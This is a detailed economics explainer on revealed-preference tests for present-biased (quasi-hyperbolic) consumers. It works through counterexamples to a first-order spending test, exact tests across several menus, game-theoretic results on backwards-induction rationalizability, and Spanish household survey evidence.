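Consumption does not have to be exactly equal for a pass to be misleading. Suppose that prices fall every period and that the household consumes at least as much in the second period as in either of the others. Since c₃ is no larger than c₂, self 2's condition keeps βδ at or below p₃/p₂. Since c₁ is no larger than c₂, self 1's effective discount factor must be at least p₂/p₁. With δ capped at 1, the factor can be that high only if μ is low enough. Self 2 must therefore pass enough of any extra money on to the third period, and how much it passes on depends on how fast marginal utility falls at c₂ compared with c₃. Echenique and Tserenjigmid turn this into a bound:

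A(c₂)/A(c₃) ≥ R(p), where R(p) = (p₂² − p₁p₃) / [p₃(p₁ − p₂)].

At prices (4, 3, 1), R(p) is (9 − 4)/1 = 5, which corresponds to μ = 3/8, the value at which the equal-consumption record passed. If the household consumed 0.98, 1 and 0.99, its absolute risk aversion would have to be at least five times as high at a consumption of 1 as at 0.99.

Economists usually assume that absolute risk aversion falls as consumption rises, because a rich person worries less than a poor one about losing a given sum. Echenique and Tserenjigmid describe the evidence for this as overwhelming. Whenever R(p) is above 1, a sophisticated household could have produced such a record only if its risk aversion rose with consumption. The required increase can be arbitrarily large, even when prices barely change. For example, R(p) is just over 10 at prices of 1.012, 1.011 and 1.

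### A stronger test, and a "solution" that is a local minimum

Adding the formula for μ to the test only partly fixes the problem. Echenique and Tserenjigmid consider this stronger version, which rejects equal consumption at prices (4, 3, 1). But they prove that when the three consumption levels are all different, any record that meets the original first-order conditions also meets the stronger ones, so the record (0.98, 1, 0.99) still passes.

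The proof relies on the freedom to choose the shape of the marginal utility curve. The original conditions fix the curve's height at three levels of consumption, and the formula for μ also restricts its slopes at the second- and third-period levels. A falling curve can pass through three separate points with any downward slope at each, if it bends sharply enough in between. When two consumption levels are equal, there is only one slope to choose for both, which is why the stronger test detects the equal-consumption case.

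Besides sharp bends, another problem is that a marginal condition can hold at a minimum as well as at a maximum, since it requires only that a small change in either direction bring no first-order gain. Echenique and Tserenjigmid give a numerical example with β = δ = 0.8 and u(c) = c − c³/3 for consumption below 1. Prices are 3.0969, 2 and 1, and the household consumes 0.04, 0.05 and 0.4698.

Marginal utility is 1 − c². Self 2's condition holds because u′(c₂)/u′(c₃) is 0.9975/0.7793 = 1.28, which equals βδp₂/p₃. Under this utility function, self 2 would spend 96% of any extra money in the second period, and with that value of μ, self 1's condition also holds. The record and these parameters therefore pass the stronger test.

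Yet 0.04 is a local minimum of self 1's payoff, and consuming either 0.02 or 0.06 in the first period would be better. This is because self 2 would spend a smaller share of an extra unit at once when it receives more money. The share is about 98% if self 1 consumes 0.06 and about 94% if self 1 consumes 0.02. Self 1 wants self 2 to save, so the more it has already left to self 2, the more it gains from leaving another unit. When the return to saving increases in this way, saving a middling amount can be worse than saving either less or more.

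Self 1's best choice is to consume about 0.073, after which self 2 would consume nothing and leave 0.468 for the last period. Blow and colleagues wrote that anyone who knew the fitted utility function could exactly replicate the household's choices, but here that person would predict second-period consumption of 0 instead of 0.05. However, self 1 would gain less than 0.02% by moving from the local minimum, where its payoff is 0.29479, to its best choice, where its payoff is 0.29484. A household that optimised only roughly might never notice the difference, so the case is better evidence of a gap in the logic than of large mistakes in practice.

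A sophisticated household with power utility, a relative risk aversion of 0.1, β of about 0.94 and δ of about 0.67 would choose this record. Such a household's self 2 spends a fixed share of whatever it receives, so self 1's payoff has a single peak. The stronger test correctly accepted the record but wrongly accepted β = δ = 0.8 with that particular utility function.

More data would not necessarily close this gap. The appendix of *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models* gives an example with an arbitrarily large set of records. Most of them fix marginal utility at many closely spaced levels of consumption, so the utility function must be almost exactly c − c³/3. Another record forces β and δ both to be 0.8. The last one places self 1 at a point that meets the marginal conditions but is a local minimum. The whole set passes the stronger test, but no sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic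 household could have produced it, because the other records rule out every alternative explanation of the last one.

### Discount factors that the test gets wrong

Researchers also use these tests to estimate how impatient and present-biased people are, as Blow and colleagues did for the Spanish households in their survey. Their method always allows δ = 1 for a household that passes. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that the set of estimates can therefore include wrong values even when the data determine the right ones. For any true β and δ below 1, they construct a record that only those values can explain in equilibrium but that also passes the first-order test with δ = 1.

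Their construction again uses equal consumption. With prices of 10, 6 and 3, self 2's condition gives βδ = 1/2, and self 1's requires an effective discount factor of 6/10. Since consumption is equal in the last two periods, μ must be 6/(6 + 3), or about 0.67. The effective discount factor is then (1 + δ)/3, so δ = 0.8 and β = 0.625. With these values, the model does generate the record as an equilibrium, whatever the household's utility function.

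If μ is free, many other pairs fit equally well:

| δ | β | μ needed to pass the first-order test | μ implied by equal consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The first-order test accepts every δ above 0.6, with β from 0.5 to 0.83. At one end of that range, the household gives every later period half the weight of the present and is otherwise perfectly patient. At the other, it has mild present bias but gives each later period little more than 60% of the weight of the one before. A policy that helps people commit to saving would look far more valuable in the first case. A researcher can use the record to rule out both cases, but only by calculating μ instead of choosing it.

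This result depends on equal consumption, which removes the utility function from the problem. One path does not normally reveal β and δ, because when consumption differs between periods, the unknown curvature of the utility function matters again, and a range of discount factors may be consistent with both equilibrium and the first-order test.

### How special the counterexamples are

Exactly equal consumption is rare, but the test can also pass records that the model cannot produce when consumption levels all differ. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, if the researcher limits how abruptly risk aversion can rise with consumption, an open set of such records passes the first-order test even though no permitted utility function can produce any of them in equilibrium. Because the set is open, a record in it stays in it after any small enough change in prices or quantities.

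In one version of the limit, they choose a number α and require that raising consumption by t multiply absolute risk aversion by at most (1 + t)^α. With α = 0, absolute risk aversion can never rise with consumption. The theorem holds for every α, however large, so it does not depend on a strict reading of the evidence about risk aversion. It also covers utility functions whose relative risk aversion, cA(c), stays between two positive bounds. Harris and Laibson made that assumption in 2001 when they derived the Euler equation that Blow and colleagues rely on.

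A household consumes 0.4, 1.2 and 0.8 at prices of 2.2, 2 and 1. This record passes the first-order test with ordinary-looking preferences, given by the power utility function u(c) = c^0.95 with δ = 1, β = 0.49 and μ = 0.08. But with this utility function, A(c) is proportional to 1/c, so self 2's actual propensity to consume would be 2/(2 + 0.8/1.2) = 0.75, more than nine times the 0.08 required to pass the test.

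Changing the utility function does not help much. R(p) is 9 at these prices, so absolute risk aversion would have to be at least nine times as high at a consumption of 1.2 as at 0.8, and relative risk aversion at least 13.5 times as high. On its own, the stronger test permits any concave utility function, including ones with implausible bends, but it rejects records like this one if the researcher also restricts the utility function.

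The problem persists in longer lives, because any of the three-period examples can serve as the last three periods of one. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also have a counterexample in which the inconsistency arises in the middle. They do not estimate how often real households pass the test by mistake. They say that the gap may call into question the success of the quasi-hyperbolic model on the Spanish data, but they do not re-examine those data. The survey records many goods and usually stops well before the end of a household's life, so the three-period examples give little idea of how many of the households that pass do so by mistake.

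### A rejection when the last period is known

A single path can also refute the quasi-hyperbolic model, for both naive and sophisticated households, if the researcher knows when spending ends. The household that consumed (3, 2, 4) at prices (8, 2, 1) passed the original test only because it might have kept spending after the third period. Suppose instead that the third period is its last and that it leaves nothing unspent.

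Consumption rises from 2 to 4 between the last two periods, so u′(2) is greater than u′(4). Self 2's condition is u′(2) = 2βδu′(4). Therefore βδ must be above 1/2.

If self 1 consumes slightly less and leaves the money to self 2, each unit that self 2 spends at once is worth βδu′(2)/2 to self 1, and each unit that self 2 saves is worth more. So however self 2 divides the money, each unit is worth at least βδu′(2)/2, which is more than u′(2)/4. Spending the unit itself is worth u′(3)/8 to self 1, so its choice is optimal only if u′(3)/8 is also more than u′(2)/4, which means u′(3) must be more than twice u′(2). This is impossible with concave utility, because marginal utility falls as consumption rises and u′(3) must therefore be less than u′(2).

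The same contradiction arises for a naive household. Self 2 has only the last period ahead of it and no later decision to mispredict, so its condition is unchanged and βδ is again above 1/2. Self 1 gives the third period more weight relative to the second than self 2 does, so it plans to consume at most 2 in the second period, which makes planned marginal utility there at least u′(2). For self 1 to prefer its own consumption to putting more money into the second period of the plan, u′(3) must be at least 4βδ times that planned marginal utility, so u′(3) must again be more than twice u′(2).

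The argument rules out every positive δ and every β up to 1, so it doesn't depend on the cap on δ. By contrast, the household with equal consumption at prices (4, 3, 1) would fit the model if δ could be 2. The argument also requires no assumption about μ or risk aversion beyond diminishing marginal utility.

Neither paper contains this calculation, and it conflicts with a claim in the published article. Echenique and Tserenjigmid state that any consumption passes their first-order test if prices fall every period and the first proportional fall is larger than the second. Their example of passing behaviour that exponential discounting cannot explain is consumption of (3, 2, 4) at prices (8, 2, 1). For the claim about passing, they cite a proof by Blow and colleagues, which chooses each propensity to consume between 0 and 1 without requiring the last to equal 1. That is reasonable for a survey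 that ends before the end of the household's life. In the three-period model, however, the third period is the last, and Echenique and Tserenjigmid's own definition sets its propensity at 1, so the record fails even the first-order test.

The claim becomes true if the inequality is reversed. With a final propensity of 1, the multiplier λₜ must rise at both steps, and by a larger factor at the second. If utility is almost linear, the multipliers are roughly proportional to 1/pₜ, so any consumption path passes the test when prices fall every period and fall proportionally more the second time, as with prices of 4, 3 and 1. The slip does not affect the counterexamples to the test, since each satisfies the first-order conditions with the last propensity set at 1.

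Household surveys seldom allow this kind of rejection, because few follow people to the end of their lives, and people who leave a bequest die without spending everything. An experimenter can create the right conditions more easily by giving subjects a fixed budget to spend over a fixed number of dates.

### Why there is still no exact test for one path

Given a single path of consumption, no known test always determines correctly whether quasi-hyperbolic discounting could have produced it. *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models* reports that Echenique and Tserenjigmid tried to find such a test and could not, and that the problem seemed intractable to them. A failed first-order test can still refute the model, as can an argument like the one for (3, 2, 4).

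The difficulty is that self 1 has to anticipate self 2's reaction. Peleg and Yaari pointed out in 1973 that this can remove the concavity that makes marginal conditions sufficient for an exponential consumer. To confirm that a record is an equilibrium, a researcher must find a whole utility function, work out what self 2 would do with every amount it might inherit, and compare self 1's choice with every alternative. The data include self 2's response to only one of those amounts.

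Echenique and Tserenjigmid still credit Blow and colleagues with progress on a very difficult problem, because a researcher can at least carry out the first-order test. Laura Blow commented on an earlier draft of the criticism, but she and her co-authors do not appear to have published a reply. Echenique and Tserenjigmid then looked for exact tests in a different setting, where the researcher observes choices from several budgets and does not restrict the form of the preferences.

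## Exact tests when several paths are observed

The sophisticated agent and the impatient exponential discounter both went home at once on a single visit to the gym, but a second visit under different rules can distinguish them. If the gym makes every new member exercise, a membership becomes the commitment contract that only the sophisticated agent wanted. The sophisticated agent then buys a membership, while the impatient agent still goes home.

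The gym example has three possible paths: go home at once, buy and exercise, or buy and then go home, which can be called quitting. Closing off one path at a time gives these choices:

| Paths available | Resolute | Naive | Sophisticated | Impatient exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Exercise | Quit | Go home | Go home |
| No quitting | Exercise | Exercise | Exercise | Go home |
| No exercising | Go home | Go home | Go home | Go home |
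| No going home at the start | Exercise | Quit | Quit | Quit |

An observer can learn from these choices without knowing any of the rewards. The sophisticated agent goes home when all three paths are open and exercises when it can't quit. Both paths were available each time, so no stable ranking explains the switch. Naivety doesn't explain it either, because the second choice shows that at the start the agent prefers exercising to going home. A naive agent with that preference would have bought the membership the first time too, expecting to use it.

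The naive agent's choices rule out sophistication. It buys and then quits when all three paths are open, but goes home when it can't exercise. A sophisticated agent with the same preferences would know that buying leads to quitting in both cases, so it would face the same two outcomes each time and have no reason to choose differently.

In both comparisons, a path that the agent doesn't take changes what it does. Similarly, Freeman (2021) found in *Revealing Naïveté and Sophistication from Procrastination and Preproperation* that an extra, unused opportunity to do a task can make a naive person finish it later and a sophisticated person finish it earlier.

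### Two selves and several menus

Echenique and Tserenjigmid study this kind of evidence in an abstract model in their 2023 working paper, *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models*. Their 2025 article concentrates on the criticism of the spending test, but they note in it that the earlier version was mainly about testing sophisticated models.

In the two-period version, self 1 chooses a first move x, and self 2 sees x and then chooses a second move y. A menu A is the set of pairs (x, y) that are possible on one occasion, and A(x) is the set of second moves available after x. The observer knows several menus, A₁, A₂ and so on, and sees one realised pair (xₖ, yₖ) from each menu Aₖ.

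There are no prices, discount factors or utility functions for consumption. Each self may rank the pairs in any order, provided the ranking is the same for every menu. It is simplest to rule out ties as well, since total indifference would again be consistent with any choice.

In each model, self 2 picks its favourite second move from those available after xₖ. The models differ in what self 1 does:

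- A naive self 1 finds its favourite pair in the whole menu and makes the first move of that pair, wrongly expecting self 2 to complete it.
- A sophisticated self 1 works out which second move self 2 would make after each first move, and chooses the best of the resulting pairs.
- A Nash self 1 takes self 2's actual second move as given and chooses the best first move to go with it.

The third model is named after Nash equilibrium, in which each player does the best it can given what the others do. One of these models rationalises the data if some ranking for self 1 and some ranking for self 2 would together produce every observed pair.

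Choices from one menu can never refute any of the three, because it is always possible that both selves ranked the observed pair first. Since the abstract model has no fixed utility function for consumption, a test based on a single path has no power, and a useful test has to compare choices across menus.

### Two menus that each lack one branch

In the gym example, one menu contained everything in the other and more. Menus don't have to be nested like this. For example, the working paper's small trees have two first moves, three second moves and two menus, each of which lacks one branch.

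Suppose a person spends each Saturday at the library or the café, and once there reads, writes letters or plays chess. The library has no chess set on the first Saturday, and the café has none on the second. The observer doesn't know whether the person thinks of chess as a treat or a waste of time.

Suppose the person goes to the library and reads on the first Saturday, then goes to the café and writes on the second. A naive person can't have done this. Their favourite plan on the first Saturday must have begun at the library, and since the library had no chess set, the plan was to read or write there. Both options were also available on the second Saturday. Yet that day they preferred a plan at the café, which must also have been to read or write, and which had been available on the first Saturday. They would have to prefer the library plan to the café plan one week and the reverse the next.

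Every plan that could explain one choice is inconsistent with the other, so the observer doesn't need to know which plan the person had, and the argument holds whether or not the person carried it out.

A sophisticated person could have made these choices. Suppose self 2 plays chess whenever it can, and self 1 considers an afternoon of chess the worst outcome at either place. Self 1 then goes wherever there is no chess set.

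If the visits are reversed, the person goes on the first Saturday to the café, which has a chess set, but writes there. On the second Saturday they go to the library, which also has one, but read there. A naive person could have done this by planning to play chess each time and then losing interest.

But this time a sophisticated person couldn't. On the second Saturday, self 2 chose to read at the library when it could also have written or played chess there. On the first Saturday, the library offered only reading and writing, so self 2 would have read there too. By going to the café, self 1 therefore showed that it preferred writing at the café to reading at the library.

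The same reasoning works in the other direction. On the first Saturday, self 2 chose to write at the café although it could have done anything else, so it would also have written there on the second Saturday, when chess was unavailable. By going to the library on the second Saturday, self 1 showed that it preferred reading there to writing at the café, which contradicts its choice on the first Saturday. The observer can use one Saturday to infer self 2's off-path behaviour on the other, which is what self 2 would have done at the place that self 1 didn't visit.

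| First Saturday (no chess at library) | Second Saturday (no chess at café) | Naive | Nash | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library, read | Café, write | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| Library, read | Café, read | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| Café, write | Library, read | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Café, read | Library, read | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |

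All four records rule out a stable ranking, because both chosen pairs were available on both Saturdays. The Nash model fails when the person reads on both days. If self 1 takes reading as given, its two choices show opposite preferences about where to read.

These two menus give the tests modest power. A person who chose at random from the five available pairs each Saturday would violate a stable ranking 48% of the time and each of the three models of changing preferences 32% of the time. These figures include cases where the person goes to the same place twice but reads one week and writes the next, which no fixed ranking for self 2 allows.

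### The exact conditions

The working paper characterises the models partly through versions of the Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference (SARP), which forbids cycles of strict revealed preference. For rankings without ties, one can derive a condition for each model directly from its definition.

All three models require self 2 to be consistent. Each observation reveals that self 2 ranks (xₖ, yₖ) above (xₖ, y) for every other y in Aₖ(xₖ), and these revealed preferences must contain no cycle. If the person never makes the same first move twice, the condition holds automatically, because the observer sees only one choice after each first move.

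For the Nash model, the same must hold for self 1. Each observation reveals that self 1 ranks (xₖ, yₖ) above (x, yₖ) for every other first move x that could have led to yₖ in that menu. If neither self's revealed preferences contain a cycle, each self has a ranking that explains all its choices, and the Nash model fits.

The naive model is harder to test because the observer never sees the plan that self 1 preferred. The condition on self 1 is that every group of menus contains a possible favourite. A possible favourite is a pair (x, y) that at least one menu in the group offers, where the person made the first move x in every menu in the group that offers the pair.

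The condition is necessary because self 1 must have a favourite among all the pairs in the group, and must have set out towards it whenever it was available. It is also sufficient, because an observer can use it to build a ranking that explains every first move. The observer finds a possible favourite for the whole set of menus, ranks it first and sets aside every menu that offered it. They then do the same for the remaining menus, ranking the next favourite second, and continue until no menus are left. The two Saturdays when the person avoided chess had no possible favourite. Each chess pair was available on only one Saturday, and the person went to the other place that day. Every other pair was available on both Saturdays, but the person went to a different place each time.

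For the sophisticated model, the observer has to work out when one menu reveals what self 2 would have done in another. Suppose that the person chose (xₖ, yₖ) from menu k and (xₗ, yₗ) from menu l, with different first moves, and that

yₗ ∈ Aₖ(xₗ) ⊆ Aₗ(xₗ).

This means that, after xₗ, menu k offered yₗ and nothing that menu l didn't also offer. Self 2 would therefore also have chosen yₗ after xₗ in menu k. Since self 1 chose xₖ instead, it must prefer (xₖ, yₖ) to (xₗ, yₗ). The condition is that the preferences revealed this way contain no cycle.

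If no first move occurs twice in the data, this condition is exact. When it holds, an observer can construct suitable rankings as follows. After each observed first move xₗ, self 2's ranking starts with everything that menu l didn't offer, followed by yₗ and then the rest. Self 1 ranks the observed pairs in an order that respects its revealed preferences and puts all other pairs below them. In any menu, a first move that self 1 rejects then leads either to an observed pair that it is known to like less or to an unobserved pair at the bottom of its ranking, so every choice is optimal.

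The problem is harder when the same first move appears in several observations, because the observer may have to combine them to predict self 2. Suppose a person at the library once read when they could have read or written, and once wrote when they could have written or played chess. Together, these observations imply that the person would read if all three were available. Neither implies this on its own, so a test that compares menus two at a time would miss it. For data with repeated first moves, the working paper gives only necessary conditions for sophistication, so, as with the spending test, only a failure is conclusive.

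### When the menus reveal too little

The test of sophistication can't reject the model unless the menus overlap in the right way, and a single new option can prevent a rejection even if nobody ever chooses it. Suppose that on the first Saturday the library had lent out its chess set but had a pack of cards, and that it had no cards on the second. The person who went to the café on the first Saturday and the library on the second would no longer contradict the sophisticated model, because self 1 might have gone to the café to stop self 2 from playing cards at the library.

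Some menus can test one model but not the other. In the gym example, comparing choices from the menu of all three paths with choices from the menu that excludes quitting can refute naivety. It can't refute sophistication if the agent goes home in the first menu, whatever it chooses from the second. If the agent then buys and exercises, an observer can suppose that it would have quit in the first menu. If it goes home again, it may like going home best.

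The working paper extends the model to more than two periods and finds that the testable content of sophistication still comes from the conflict between the first self and the later ones. When no first move repeats, the observer sees the later selves' choices after each first move only once, and can always find preferences that explain those choices. Any contradiction must then be in the first self's ranking.

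However, disagreement between later selves can prevent a rejection. Suppose a person decides in the morning whether to stay at home or go out. If they go out, they choose in the evening between the cinema and the pub, and at the pub they decide whether to have one drink or many. When all these options are available, they go to the cinema. When the pub serves only one drink per customer, they stay at home.

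If the evening and late-night selves have the same ranking, the person's choices refute sophistication. A later self that chose the cinema from the larger menu would also choose it from the smaller one, so the morning self would be deciding between home and the cinema both times. But sophistication can explain the choices if the rankings differ. Suppose the evening self likes one drink best and many drinks least, while the late-night self always wants many. The evening self then goes to the cinema if drinks are unlimited and to the pub if they are limited. A morning self that likes the cinema best and the pub least would go out in the first case and stay at home in the second, as the person did.

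The tests also require each self's preferences to stay fixed across menus. If the person took up chess between the two Saturdays, or heard that the café had become noisy, the comparison would be invalid. Nishimura (2021), in *Revealed Preferences of Individual Players in Sequential Games*, points out the less obvious assumption that later choices may depend on what earlier players did, but not on what else those players could have done. This assumption fails if a person who reads at the library starts writing letters there because they regret missing a game of chess at the café.

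A researcher can try to meet these requirements by giving the same person different menus within a short time. Giving the menus to different people avoids the problem of learning but requires the groups to have the same preferences, because a pattern that refutes a model for one person may be consistent with it if two people made the choices.

### Observing every possible menu

Before Echenique and Tserenjigmid, Ray and Zhou's *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences* (2000) gave a similar test for games between different people. The players move in turn through a known game tree and see all previous moves. An observer can remove any set of branches and see the outcome of every resulting smaller tree. Ray and Zhou proved that, given these data, three conditions hold exactly when some strict preferences make every outcome a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player chooses optimally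 at every point, including points that play never reaches. This is the sophisticated model with a different player at each decision.

The conditions mostly concern trees with only two outcomes. In such a tree, the player who decides between the outcomes reveals which one they prefer. No player's revealed preferences may contain a cycle. The outcome must also stay the same if play begins partway along the path the players took. Finally, if a player could have left the path, play must reach the actual outcome when the only other outcome available is the one that leaving would have produced.

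The sophisticated agent's choices in the gym example meet all three conditions, and Ray and Zhou have an example with the same pattern. One person with a stable ranking couldn't make these choices, because the agent picks exercising over going home, going home over quitting, and quitting over exercising. The cycle disappears if the first two preferences belong to self 1 and the last to self 2. The naive agent fails the final condition because it quits when all three paths are open, but goes home when the only alternative is to buy and quit.

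Even with complete data, some preferences remain unknown. Ray and Zhou note that an observer can never learn how a player ranks two outcomes if the player can't switch between them by changing their own action. At the gym, self 2 acts only after self 1 has bought a membership, so no menu reveals whether self 2 wishes self 1 had stayed away.

The main drawback is the amount of data required. The gym example has only four menus with more than one path, but two places and three activities give six paths and 57 such menus. In the Saturdays example, two menus were enough to refute a model. Ray and Zhou acknowledged that their conditions would still be necessary with limited observations, but said it was "far from obvious" that they would be sufficient. The condition on overlapping menus solves this problem for two selves, as long as first moves don't repeat.

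Complete data can also show where a model fails. Ray and Snyder's *Observable Implications of Nash and Subgame-Perfect Behavior in Extensive Games* (2003) gives separate conditions for Nash and subgame perfect behaviour that identify the player and the decision responsible for a violation. Their Nash model allows more behaviour than a model that fixes self 2's move, because a player may have any belief about how the next player would respond to a move that nobody makes.

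One of their examples could describe a person invited to a party. When every option is open, the person stays at home. If they have to attend, they leave early. They prefer leaving early to staying at home, and staying at home to leaving late. A sophisticated person would therefore go to the party. Staying at home is consistent with Nash behaviour if the person wrongly believes that they would leave late, and they never discover the mistake because they never go.

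Nishimura tests whether the first player is rational without assuming that anyone else is. The observer sees what actually happens after each possible first move, and checks whether the first player chooses the best of those results according to some stable ranking. Applied to one person over time, the test could show that self 1 predicts self 2 correctly even if self 2's choices follow no consistent preferences. Self 1 might therefore still predict correctly when the full sophisticated model fails.

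### When the observer doesn't know the tree

All these tests depend on knowing who could do what, and in which order. Bossert and Sprumont (2013) proved in *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable* that if an observer sees only the set of available outcomes and the outcome that occurs, no pattern of choices from a finite set can rule out that the players correctly anticipate one another. For any such pattern, there is some game tree, with some players and strict preferences, that would produce it. In one of their examples, the group chooses one of three outcomes when all are available, but rejects it when it is paired with either of the others.

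The naive agent at the gym is an example. With the real tree, its choices refute sophistication. Suppose instead that the observer records only "exercise", "quit" or "go home" and doesn't know when the agent made each decision. The same four outcomes could come from a tree in which self 1 either picks "quit" immediately or leaves self 2 to choose between "exercise" and "go home". Let self 1 prefer going home to quitting and quitting to exercising, and let self 2 prefer exercising to going home. When all three options are available, self 1 foresees that self 2 would exercise, so it picks "quit". When exercising is unavailable, self 1 leaves the choice to self 2, which goes home. The outcomes from the other two menus also match the naive agent's. The observer therefore can't tell whether the agent is naive in the real tree or sophisticated in this one.

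Bossert and Sprumont's general proof builds larger trees out of smaller ones. They start with a stable ranking and count the exceptions, which are the menus where the observed choice isn't the highest-ranked option. If there are at least two, they take two of them and construct two simpler patterns of choice, each of which corrects one exception. Repeating this process gives a tree for each simpler pattern. They then add a player who chooses between the two trees. In each of the two exceptions, one tree leads to the observed choice and the other to the corrected one, and the new player prefers the observed choice. In all other menus, both trees lead to the same choice.

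This freedom depends partly on allowing the same outcome to appear at several places in the tree. Bossert and Sprumont note that Xu and Zhou's earlier analysis, which allowed each outcome to appear only once, did restrict the possible choices. Rehbeck (2014), in *Every choice correspondence is backwards-induction rationalizable*, extended Bossert and Sprumont's result to players who may be indifferent between outcomes, and Li and Tang (2017), in *Every random choice rule is backwards-induction rationalizable*, extended it to random choices.

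A researcher who studies one person over time has an advantage over an observer who knows nothing about the tree, because the dates show the order in which the person's selves choose. But the dates don't show which options were available. A researcher who didn't know about the pack of cards at the library would wrongly conclude that the person who went to the café was not sophisticated.

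## Evidence from household spending surveys

Surveys rarely record the same household choosing from several known menus, so economists who study ordinary spending usually have only one path of spending over time for each household. Blow and colleagues had such paths for 3,134 Spanish households and tested each household separately.

The Spanish Continuous Family Expenditure Survey interviewed about 3,200 households every quarter and replaced an eighth of them each time, so it followed a household for at most eight quarters. Blow and colleagues used 21,866 quarterly records from 1985 to early 1997, about seven per household. They divided spending on non-durables into 14 groups, such as petrol, tobacco and restaurant meals. They analysed each household separately, which allowed tastes and discount factors to differ between households.

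Blow and colleagues kept only couples in which the husband had a full-time job outside agriculture and the wife was out of the labour force throughout, to make the test's assumption of perfect foresight more plausible. Discounted prices followed steady trends, so a household could have predicted them fairly well. But the prices are national indices and the interest rate is an average for consumer loans, so neither is exactly what a given household faced.

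Almost 94% of the households satisfied GARP, so stable tastes could explain how they divided their spending between goods. Only 2.0%, or about 62 households, were consistent with exponential discounting, while 44.5% passed the quasi-hyperbolic test. The quasi-hyperbolic pass rate fell to 19.5% when Blow and colleagues restricted the utility function to families that include power utility. This rate is the same whether households are assumed to be naive or sophisticated, because no household failed the extra condition for naive ones.

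### How often random spending would pass

The quasi-hyperbolic test is looser than the exponential one, so more households were bound to pass it. To allow for this, Blow and colleagues use an index that the economist Reinhard Selten proposed for comparing theories:

m = r − a,

where r is the share of households that pass and a is the share of all possible spending paths that would pass. They estimate a by simulating random spending within each household's budget. A theory that permits everything scores 0, because r and a are both 1. A theory scores close to 1 if nearly every household obeys it and hardly any random path does.

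Blow and colleagues print r and m, so subtracting one from the other gives a:

| Model | Households that pass (r) | Random paths that would pass (a) | Selten's index (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable tastes over goods (GARP) | 93.7% | 92.8% | 0.009 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, any concave utility | 44.5% | 37.0% | 0.074 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, restricted utility | 19.5% | 15.8% | 0.037 |
| Exponential | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.001 |

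A test's power against random spending is 1 − a, where a is the share of random spending patterns that pass. The GARP test has a power of only 7%, so the high pass rate among real households is almost uninformative. The exponential discounting test has a power of 98%, but real households passed it no more often than random spending patterns did, within sampling error.

The quasi-hyperbolic model did better than chance by a small but real margin of 7.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.9. If some households followed the model exactly and the rest spent at random, only about 12% would have to follow it to produce the pass rate of 44.5%, because 37% of the random spenders would pass by luck.

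Random spending is also a weak benchmark. A household that never thinks about the future can pass the quasi-hyperbolic test if it spends the same amount of money every quarter and always divides it between goods in the same proportions. Such a household behaves as if it had logarithmic utility, with the marginal utility of each good proportional to its undiscounted price. The multiplier is the ratio of marginal utility to discounted price, so it grows at the rate of interest. The test requires only that the multiplier rise, so the household passes whenever the interest rate is positive.

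The prices limited the test's power too. Cosaert and Potoms (2024), in *Intertemporal Consumption with Anticipating, Remembering, and Experiencing Selves*, use the same survey and note that discounted prices were falling. If all of them had fallen in the same proportion, the test could not have rejected any household, just as it cannot with a single good whose price keeps falling. It has power only because some prices fell faster than others.

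Blow and colleagues also found that heavy smokers were about 5 percentage points more likely to pass than other households, as were households that spent very little on health. We would expect this if passing were a sign of present bias, but there are other explanations. People who spend little on health may simply be healthy, and smoking is habit-forming, while the test assumes no habit formation. Heavy drinkers were no more likely to pass than anyone else. Each additional quarter of data lowered the chance of passing by about 4 points, so some households may have passed only because the survey stopped following them.

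### What the recovered discount factors mean

For the households that passed, Blow and colleagues report an average δ of 0.957 per quarter and an average β of 0.836. The middle 80% of estimates run from 0.92 to nearly 1 for δ and from 0.73 to 0.93 for β. At the average values, a household gives next quarter's utility 0.80 times the weight of this quarter's, and each later quarter about 4% less weight than the one before.

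These averages are less precise than they look. For each household, the test accepts every δ from some lower limit up to 1, and the reported distribution spreads each household over its whole range. The β figures describe the highest value that the test accepts at each δ, but it also accepts any lower β, however close to 0. So 0.836 is an average upper limit, and the data put no limit on how severe present bias might be.

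Echenique and Tserenjigmid showed that even these ranges can contain values that could not have generated the data, and that some households may pass when no values could have generated their data. The rejections still hold, so given the test's assumptions, the 55.5% of households that failed are not quasi-hyperbolic discounters. About 6% failed because their tastes over goods were unstable, and the other 49% because they were too patient for the model. Since some households may have passed wrongly, the model can explain at most the 44.5% that passed. An exact test might pass fewer households, but it would also reject more random paths, so it isn't clear whether Selten's index would rise or fall.

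The restricted version gives some indication, because assuming power utility removes much of the freedom to choose the propensity to consume that makes the general test too lax. Among those that passed the general test, 44% of households and 43% of random paths also passed the restricted one, so real households met the additional condition hardly more often than random paths did.

### Couples who disagree

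Every household in Blow and colleagues' sample was a couple, but their test treats a household as one person. Two people who each discount exponentially can appear present-biased when they decide together. Suppose one partner has a δ of 0.9 and the other 0.5, and they give each other's wishes equal weight whenever they make a decision. Their joint weights on the present and the next three periods are 1, 0.70, 0.53 and 0.43. The weight falls by 30%, then 24%, then 19%, much as it would for a hyperbolic discounter.

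If the couple can have a treat worth 10 to each of them now or one worth 14 next period, they compare 10 with 9.8 and take it now. If they make the same choice a period in advance, they compare 7.0 with 7.4 and decide to wait. Neither partner's preference has changed, since the patient one always wants to wait and the impatient one never does. The couple's decision changes because the impatient partner cares so little about distant periods that the patient partner's wishes dominate when they plan ahead.

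Blow and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, citing Jackson and Yariv (2015) among others, and say it may account for the apparent present bias in their data. In *Consume Now or Later?*, Adams-Prassl, Cherchye and colleagues (2014) tested it on households from the same survey, using a model in which each person's preferences are stable but the household can renegotiate. According to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, allowing limited differences in time preference within the household was enough to explain 98.4% of the sample.

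That pass rate is far higher than the quasi-hyperbolic model's, but it needs the same scrutiny as GARP's 93.7%. A model with two people who have separate discount factors and shifting influence is very flexible, and the pass rate alone doesn't show how often random spending would also pass.

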